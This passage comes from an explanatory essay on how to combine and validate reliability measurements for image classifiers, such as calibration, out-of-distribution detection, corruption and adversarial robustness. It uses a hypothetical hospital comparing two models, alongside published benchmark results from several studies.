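The geometric mean is also sensitive to small errors in property scores near zero. If Model A gave 6 correct answers out of 128 under attack instead of 13, its geometric mean would fall by about 0.08 and its arithmetic mean by about 0.01. A single property score of zero makes the whole score zero. This would be a problem on a strong attack test, where most ordinary models score close to zero and the ranking would depend on tiny differences between them.

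The geometric mean also requires positive numbers, so it can't combine standardized scores, which are negative for every below-average result, or HR property scores when the calibration score is negative. Hesse and colleagues use it only to combine raw results within one property, so that measurements with larger numbers don't outweigh those with smaller ones.

### Minimum requirements

If near-total failure under attack is unacceptable, the hospital can exclude any model that falls below a minimum, however well it does on the other measurements. Requiring an accuracy under attack of at least 0.30 would exclude Model A and keep Model B, while requiring an AUROC of at least 0.85 instead would do the reverse. If the hospital requires both, neither model is acceptable, which no average would have shown.

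Florez-Zela (2026), in *Beyond aggregate scores*, reports exactly that result for driver monitoring. He tested six small models that decide from a camera image whether a driver's eye is open. He set two main requirements in advance:

- The model must process a pair of eye images within 33.3 milliseconds in 95% of runs on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded use. That is fast enough for 30 pairs a second.
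- The model must recognize at least half of the open eyes and at least half of the blinks under each of 21 kinds of image fault, made up of noise, blur and changes in brightness.

| Model | Time for a pair of eyes (milliseconds) | Worst share recognized in either class | Meets the time limit | Meets the recognition minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 12.7 | 0% | yes | no |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 23.6 | 18% | yes | no |
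| EfficientNet-B0 | 46.9 | 16% | no | no |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 50.9 | 1% | no | no |
| DeiT-Tiny | 52.7 | 31% | no | no |
| RepViT-M1.0 | 64.1 | 0% | no | no |

No model met both requirements, and Florez-Zela didn't lower them afterwards. He also re-examined an older score for four of the models, a weighted combination of accuracy, explainability, efficiency and robustness. He calculated it for all 176,851 combinations of weights in steps of 0.01. ShuffleNetV2 came first in 74.57% of them, even though it is one of the two models that recognized none of the eyes in one class under at least one image fault. Each of the 24 possible orders of the four models occurred under at least one weighting.

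The ranking also depends on how strict the recognition minimum is. A model has to pass 42 checks (two classes under 21 faults), and 15 of the faults are random noise, in five versions at each of three strengths. Three models gave the same answer for all or nearly all images, under 5, 10 and 15 of the faults respectively. Those multiples of five suggest that the noise caused all of these failures. If in-car cameras rarely produce such noise, the test may exclude models that would work acceptably. Florez-Zela describes the minimum as a way to compare models, not as a safety standard, so passing it wouldn't show that a model is safe.

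When a minimum is set, a small measurement error can also change the decision. Suppose Model B's true accuracy under attack is 0.40 and the hospital requires at least 0.35. On 128 random scans, Model B would fail about one time in nine by chance. The hospital can reduce this risk by testing more scans, or by repeating the test when a result is close to the limit.

### Pareto comparison

A Pareto comparison needs no weights. The tester discards every model that another model dominates, and the Clinical Reliability Score also uses this dominance test. In the earlier example, the tester would discard Model C, because Model B beats it on every measurement, and keep Models A and B, because each beats the other on at least one.

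The method discards fewer models as the list of properties grows. If the nine QUBA measurements were unrelated, about 260 of 326 models would remain on average. Most of the measurements are positively correlated, so the real number must be smaller, but it would probably still be far too large for a buyer who wants one model.

Florez-Zela combines the two approaches by comparing only models that meet the minimum requirements. Otherwise, a useless model could stay on the list just because it is the fastest. In his study, no model met the requirements. The hospital could probably get a short list by applying minimum requirements and then a Pareto comparison, and would need weights only to choose from that list.

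### Sampling error

Corso and colleagues attacked 128 images per model, which is few for a property with so much influence. With that many random scans, the attack test alone gives Model B's HR score a standard error of about 0.010. (A standard error is about half of a 95% margin.)

The margin calculated earlier implies a standard error of about 0.011 for the gap between the two models. Model B's original lead of 0.026 is more than twice that, so it is probably real. On the stretched accuracy scale, Model A leads by 0.0016, about a seventh of the standard error, so its lead could easily be due to chance. To confirm a gap that small, the hospital would have to attack about 23,000 scans per model.

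Testing both models on the same scans lets us estimate the gap between them more precisely, because a scan that can be altered to fool one model can often be altered to fool the other. If Model B withstands the attack on every scan where Model A does, the standard error of the gap falls from 0.011 to about 0.009.

The other measurements have errors too, and the bootstrap is a simple way to account for them all. The tester draws a new set of scans at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculates the whole composite, and does this many times. Salla and colleagues did it 100 times for their language models and concluded that a difference such as 0.75 versus 0.76 isn't meaningful.

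A bootstrap should draw the units that vary independently. Florez-Zela drew whole participants instead of single images, because images of one person's eyes resemble each other. The hospital should likewise draw patients if some have several scans.

### Varying everything at once

A hospital can combine these checks in one procedure:

1. Remove models that fail a minimum requirement.
2. Choose the scales and types of average that it considers defensible.
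3. Draw a random set of weights, and a new set of scans by bootstrap.
4. Calculate the composite for every remaining model and note which one leads.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times for each scale and average, and report how often each model leads.

With two models, there is a shortcut for the random weights. Divide Model B's lead on adversarial robustness by the sum of that lead and one of Model A's leads, do this for each of Model A's four leads, and multiply the results:

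(0.340 ÷ 0.400) × (0.340 ÷ 0.349) × (0.340 ÷ 0.380) × (0.340 ÷ 0.440) = 0.57

Model B therefore leads under 57% of all possible weightings. The first row below instead keeps the weights equal and varies the samples, with 128 attacked scans and 1,024 ordinary scans for each model:

| How often Model B leads | Plain accuracy | Stretched accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights, new scans | 99% | 45% |
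| Arithmetic mean, random weights, same scans | 57% | 43% |
| Geometric mean, random weights, same scans | 85% | 75% |

Drawing new scans as well as new weights changes the last two rows by less than one percentage point, so in this example the weights matter far more than the scans. The 99% in the first row would be misleading on its own, because it means only that Model B would almost certainly rank first again on new scans if the hospital kept the same weights, scale and average.

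As Florez-Zela stresses, the share of weightings under which a model leads is also not the probability that the model is better. In the 57% figure, a weighting that puts nearly everything on calibration counts as much as one close to equal weights, though few hospitals would defend the first. Limiting the weights to a range that people can agree on is more informative. Model B leads on the plain accuracy scale under every weighting that gives each property at least 0.16, but on the stretched scale, moving less than half a percentage point of weight to adversarial robustness is enough to change the leader.

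## Does a higher score mean a more reliable system in use?

A composite score would be good evidence of reliability in use if it predicted failures that played no part in its calculation. To check this, a tester can leave one shift, attack or task out of the composite, rank the models, and see whether the higher-ranked ones also do better on the omitted test. When Lin and colleagues did this for their Clinical Reliability Score, the ranking only partly predicted results on the omitted task. The stability test by Hesse and colleagues doesn't show whether the QUBA score predicts such failures, because a ranking can be stable and still predict them poorly.

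In the Stanford results, most changes to training improved only one measurement. CSET sees this as a reason to doubt that improving the five measured properties would also improve unmeasured ones, including performance in the real world. But pre-training improved several measurements at once, and CSET suggests that it may improve a model at a more fundamental level.

### How each measurement can mislead

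Hesse and colleagues call all their test procedures proxies, including those for calibration, detection and attacks, and warn that other procedures may lead to different conclusions.

The ECE can understate calibration errors when it is computed with too few confidence groups, and even 15 can be too few. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 scans, Model A gives 500 scans a confidence of 0.99 and gets 94% of them right, and gives another 300 a confidence of 0.94 and gets 99% right. Its confidence is off by five percentage points on both sets, so these 800 scans should add 0.04 to the ECE. But if the tester uses 15 groups of equal width, all confidences above 0.933 fall into one group, where the overconfidence and underconfidence mostly cancel, and the 800 scans add only 0.01.

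A weak classifier can also have a low calibration error. ResNet50, an older network that ranks 214th of 326 on the QUBA score, has a calibration error of 0.0021, about half that of the top-ranked EVA02-B/14. But ResNet50's accuracy is only 76%, and it keeps just 51% of that accuracy on corrupted images. EVA02-B/14 has an accuracy of 88% and keeps 81% of it.

Whether longer training appears to improve calibration can depend on the measure. Hesse and colleagues compared five ResNets with versions trained for much longer under two recipes. Average ECE rose from 0.040 with standard training to 0.085 and 0.103 with the longer recipes. But on the QUBA calibration measure, averaged over 19 networks, the same two recipes did better than standard training (0.0030 and 0.0026, against 0.0044). Hesse and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice of networks. They may be right, but the QUBA measure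 multiplies the ECE by a second error measure before taking the root, so an improvement in the second could outweigh a worse ECE.

A detection score can depend more on the choice of foreign inputs than on the classifier. In *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Spratling (2023) trained small networks in five ways on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 network trained on attacked images had an AUROC of 0.79 when the foreign inputs were photos of house numbers, but 0.27 for images with scrambled pixels and 0.16 for random noise. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the network was usually more confident about noise than about real pictures.

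Changing the detector can also help one network while hurting another. Spratling set the threshold so that each CIFAR-10 network accepted 95% of the ordinary images it classified correctly. The ordinary network then rejected 75% of images from unknown classes with the max softmax detector and 81% with the energy-based detector. For a network trained with RegMixup, which adds blends of two images to the training set, the same switch lowered the share from 69% to 60%.

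Attack results apply only to the kind and size of attack tested. Spratling ran AutoAttack with two limits, one that caps the change to each pixel at 8 brightness steps and one that caps the total change, so the attack can alter a few pixels a lot. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images classified 4% of the pictures correctly under the per-pixel limit and 38% under the total limit. Its property score for adversarial robustness would be 0.05 with the first limit and 0.43 with the second. This difference changes the HR score by 0.076, about three times Model B's lead over Model A.

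Hesse and colleagues also compared robustness to their two simple attacks with robustness to AutoAttack, and the two measures rank models differently, with a rank correlation of 0.64 across the model collection. They preferred the simple attacks partly because other researchers had criticized AutoAttack for changing images so much that the tampering is easy to detect. But the simple attacks can make a model look robust when it isn't, as happened with the long-trained networks.

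Published attack results are even harder to compare when papers omit the attack settings. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for classifier robustness, reported that an attack's power depends heavily on its parameters and that papers rarely specified them.

### Counting errors at one threshold

The usual measurements also don't test a classifier the way people would use it. Testers measure accuracy without letting the model reject any images, and they measure detection without checking whether the model labels the accepted images correctly. For example, a program that flagged every foreign scan and gave the others random diagnoses would have a perfect AUROC for detection.

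A hospital has to set one threshold and apply it to every scan, familiar or foreign. Spratling's benchmark counts errors under that condition, with a measure adapted from one that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model handles an image correctly in two cases:

- It accepts the image and names the right class.
- It rejects an image that it would have got wrong. Every foreign image belongs here, because the model has no right class for it.

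The detection accuracy rate (DAR) is the share of images that the model handles correctly. The tester calculates it separately for five types of data and averages the results. Spratling (2025) published the final version in *Neural Networks*.

For CIFAR-10, the clean images are the ordinary test set, and the corrupted images are the same pictures with noise, blur, simulated weather and similar distortions added. AutoAttack generates the attacked images. The unknown classes come from photos of textures, house numbers and the CIFAR-100 classes. The unrecognisable images are random noise, random blobs, and test pictures with scrambled pixels or a randomized frequency pattern.

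These are the results for the five networks, in per cent. PixMix is a training method that blends pictures with abstract patterns. For comparison, the last column gives the average of four HR property scores, calculated from the same networks' standard results with the per-pixel attack. This average leaves out calibration, which the benchmark doesn't test.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Unknown classes | Unrecognisable | Average DAR | Four HR property scores |
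|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 0.66 |
| Noisy images | 89.2 | 84.9 | 29.6 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 62.4 | 0.69 |
| Attacked images | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 | 0.77 |
| PixMix | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 74.3 | 0.72 |
| RegMixup | 93.3 | 82.2 | 14.8 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 69.9 | 0.69 |

The network trained on attacked images ranks first on the HR property scores but last on average DAR. Calibration could change the HR order only if PixMix had an ECE about 0.12 lower.

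Most of the reversal comes from the unrecognisable images. The adversarially trained network's average AUROC on these images looks respectable at 0.73, but the network rejects only 13% of them at the fixed threshold. The two measures also have different baselines, since random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 but rejects only about 5% of foreign images at this threshold.

Spratling argues that averaging the standard measurements is meaningless because they are in different units. The HR score puts them on a common scale, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because 0.01 of AUROC and 0.01 of accuracy still measure different things. An increase of one percentage point in the DAR always means that the classifier handles one more image in a hundred correctly.

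Rejecting a known image that the model would have got wrong counts as a full success in the DAR. The ordinary CIFAR-100 network classifies only 50% of corrupted images correctly but has a DAR of 68% on them, so at least 18 points come from refusals. In a hospital, each refusal is a scan that a doctor has to read. The threshold makes both models refuse 5% of their correct answers, so Model A, which has fewer errors to reject, has a slightly lower best possible DAR on familiar scans (95.2%) than Model B (95.5%).

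The threshold and the detector also affect the ranking. If the threshold is set to accept 99% of each network's correct answers instead of 95%, the ordinary network drops from third place to last, and the share of unknown classes it rejects falls from 75% to 39%. With the energy-based detector at the 95% threshold, the ordinary network overtakes RegMixup, 66.7 to 65.2. PixMix stays first in every case.

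Spratling also tested leading models from the RobustBench leaderboards and concluded that even they are vulnerable to certain types of data. Across the tested networks, the weakest results were almost always on attacked or unrecognisable images.

### Risk, coverage and two confidence scores

A risk-coverage curve shows how the system performs at every threshold, not just one. Coverage is the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that it gets wrong, counting every accepted foreign input as wrong. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

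A system can also use two scores instead of one. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use one score for whether the input is familiar and another for whether the predicted class is right, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an input only if it passes both. They rate the result with precision and recall:

Precision = correct accepted answers ÷ all accepted inputs

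Recall = correct accepted answers ÷ all familiar inputs

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

DS-F1 (DS stands for double scoring) is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds can reach. DS-AURC is the lowest risk that any pair can reach at each level of coverage, averaged over those levels.

Suppose the hospital runs Model A on ten scans:

| Scan | Type | Model's answer | Confidence | Familiarity |
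|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | familiar | right | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 2 | familiar | right | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | familiar | right | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 4 | familiar | right | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | familiar | right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 6 | familiar | wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 7 | familiar | wrong | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 8 | foreign | wrong | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 9 | foreign | wrong | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 10 | foreign | wrong | 0.50 | 0.65 |

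With confidence alone, the best threshold is 0.70. The system then accepts seven scans, including two foreign ones, so precision and recall are both 5/7 and F1 is 0.71. With thresholds of 0.65 for confidence and 0.55 for familiarity, it accepts exactly the five correct answers, so precision rises to 1, recall stays at 5/7, and F1 rises to 0.83.

No thresholds could do better, because the model misclassifies two of the seven familiar scans. By contrast, the DAR for this sorting would be 100%.

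To calculate the area, the hospital finds the lowest risk when the system accepts one familiar scan, then two, and so on up to seven, and averages the seven risks. With confidence alone, the risks are 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 2/7, 3/8 and 4/9, which average 0.27. With both scores, the first five risks are 0 and the last two are 1/6 and 2/7, which brings the average to 0.06.

| | Best F1 | Average risk |
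|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Familiarity only | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.06 |

The gains on real images are much smaller. Li and colleagues tested a classifier for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet with the foreign images from OpenOOD. "Near" images resemble the training classes, and "far" ones, such as textures, are plainly different. They used max softmax as the confidence score and tried 18 others as the second score. This table shows the best of the 18 in each case:

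| | DS-F1, max softmax alone | DS-F1, best second score | DS-AURC, max softmax alone | DS-AURC, best second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet, near | 0.706 | 0.707 | 0.241 | 0.226 |
| ImageNet, far | 0.791 | 0.796 | 0.098 | 0.077 |

The second score hardly helps with near images, which are harder and probably matter more to a hospital. Li and colleagues report that double scoring consistently beats single scoring, but double scoring can't do worse on these measures, because the search over pairs of thresholds includes pairs in which one threshold accepts everything, which is equivalent to single scoring.

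The thresholds also come from the test images themselves, which nobody can do in use. Li and colleagues checked how much this matters by choosing thresholds on one mix of images (CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the foreign inputs) and applying them to another (CIFAR-100 with handwritten digits):

| F1 on the second mix | Thresholds from the first mix | Best thresholds for the second mix |
|---|---|---|
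| Confidence only | 0.244 | 0.272 |
| Familiarity only | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| Both | 0.260 | 0.319 |

Double scoring still comes first with thresholds chosen in advance, but its F1 drops from 0.319 to 0.260, which is lower than the familiarity score alone achieves with the best threshold. DS-F1 therefore measures how well a system could do if somebody already knew which inputs it would receive. The best confidence threshold was 0.93 on the first mix and 0.37 on the second, so a hospital could easily choose a poor one.

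The second score can also change which training method looks better. Li and colleagues compare ordinary training with CutMix, which pastes parts of one training picture into another. A classifier trained with CutMix is slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 and better at detecting handwritten digits, but it is worse at giving its own errors low confidence. They conclude that ordinary training is better overall. Ordinary training does better on near images with all nine scores in their comparison, but on far images CutMix has the higher DS-F1 when the second score is OpenMax or KNN.

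The same paper also proposes a training method, SURE+, which reaches a DS-F1 of 0.707 on near images and 0.614 on far ones using max softmax alone. Classifiers trained with SURE+ are 4.3 percentage points more accurate than those trained the ordinary way, so some of its lead comes from accuracy rather than better rejection.

### Do the published results predict the tests left out?

Both studies published enough figures for a small version of the validation test. With Spratling's five CIFAR-10 networks, you can average the DAR over four types of data and compare the ranking with the one on the fifth:

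| Type left out | Rank correlation | Leader on the other four | Leader's result on the missing type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5 | PixMix | 92.9%, third |
| Corrupted | 0.7 | PixMix | 85.4%, first |
| Attacked | −0.7 | PixMix | 5.6%, fourth |
| Unknown classes | 0.4 | PixMix | 88.0%, first |
| Unrecognisable | −0.1 | trained on attacked images | 13.3%, last |

Five networks are too few for the correlations alone to mean much, but the last row shows a serious failure. Without the unrecognisable images, the benchmark would have led users to choose a network that accepts 87% of them. Spratling added both unrecognisable and attacked images because the earlier benchmark by Zhu and colleagues had neither.

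The ranking carries over somewhat better to another task. The rank correlation between the average DARs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is 0.6, and PixMix ranks first on both. But RegMixup falls from second to fourth, mainly because it rejects 90% of unrecognisable images on CIFAR-10 and only 29% on CIFAR-100.

Li and colleagues' results allow a similar check on eight training methods for CIFAR-100. With max softmax alone, the rank correlation between DS-F1 on near images and DS-F1 on far images is exactly zero. SURE+ comes first on both, but its predecessor, SURE, is third on near images and last on far ones. The ranking on near images mostly follows plain accuracy (rank correlation 0.83), but the ranking on far images doesn't (−0.19).

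These checks cover small sets of networks on small images, so they can't establish whether a higher HR or QUBA score means a more reliable system in use. They do suggest that a ranking is more likely to hold for a mild variation of a test already in the composite than for a new kind of failure.

### What mix of inputs, and what cost for each error?

An error count is easy to interpret only if the mix of inputs is stated. Spratling's average weights each type of data equally, as if one input in five were an attack and two in five came from none of the classes the classifier was trained on. If 90% of inputs were clean, 8% corrupted and 2% from unknown classes, PixMix's lead over ordinary training would shrink from 11.3 points to 0.4.

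The mix of scans can also reverse a ranking. In the example with ten scans, confidence alone has a higher F1 (0.71) than familiarity alone (0.67). If each of the three foreign scans arrived ten times, confidence alone would reach at most 0.38 and familiarity alone 0.62, because two of the foreign scans have high confidence but low familiarity.

The best threshold also depends on the mix of inputs. On clean images, Spratling's ordinary CIFAR-10 network handles 94.7% correctly at the looser threshold and 93.2% at the stricter one. On images from unknown classes, it handles 39.0% correctly at the looser threshold and 74.6% at the stricter one. The looser threshold causes fewer errors as long as less than about 4% of the inputs come from unknown classes.

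That calculation treats a needless referral to a doctor and an accepted wrong answer as equally bad. If an accepted wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times as harmful, the stricter threshold is better even when no foreign images arrive. A missed tumour seems far more than 1.6 times as harmful as a needless referral. F1 also includes a judgement about the relative harm of different errors, since it gives precision and recall equal importance.

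In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the possible inputs into many small cells, estimate how robust the classifier is in each one, and weight the cells by how often such inputs occur in the application. The result is a probability of misclassification per input, with a stated level of confidence. They demonstrated the method only on simplified cases.

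A crude version for the hospital could treat each source of scans as one cell. Suppose 70% of the scans come from its own scanner, 20% from the second hospital and 10% from the third. With the error rates from the earlier example, Model A would get 76 of every 1,000 scans wrong and Model B 136. Model B does worse here than on the HR score because this calculation includes no attacks. The hospital also has to know the mix, which can change when it buys a new scanner.

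### Can a single test be enough?

CSET argues that a single technical specification or testing procedure for reliability "would be mistaken". It uses the US standards agency NIST's definition, under which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. This leaves open what "as required" means and which conditions count. A system that adapts well to a new environment may still be easy to fool, so CSET wants requirements to specify which aspects of reliability matter for each use and how to test them.

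For a similar reason, Corso and colleagues set no pass mark. An HR score of 0.77 could be good enough for sorting wildlife photos but far too low for an aircraft.

Testing a system properly for one use is expensive, and a buyer can't do it for 326 models. The buyer can use a composite score to choose a few candidates, then test those on its own inputs. For this purpose, the score only has to put the best model on the shortlist, which is a much weaker requirement than ranking it first.

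I think shortlisting is the best use for a composite, but a shortlist can leave out the models a buyer needs. A buyer worried about strong attacks who shortlisted the original QUBA top five would have missed all five models that lead under AutoAttack. A shortlist of the top three CIFAR-10 networks by average DAR would leave out the only network that handles most attacked images correctly.

The hospital can avoid this by applying its minimum requirements before sorting by the average, and by also shortlisting the best model on each property it cares about. Models A and B would then probably both reach the final test, which should use the hospital's own mix of scans and a threshold chosen in advance.
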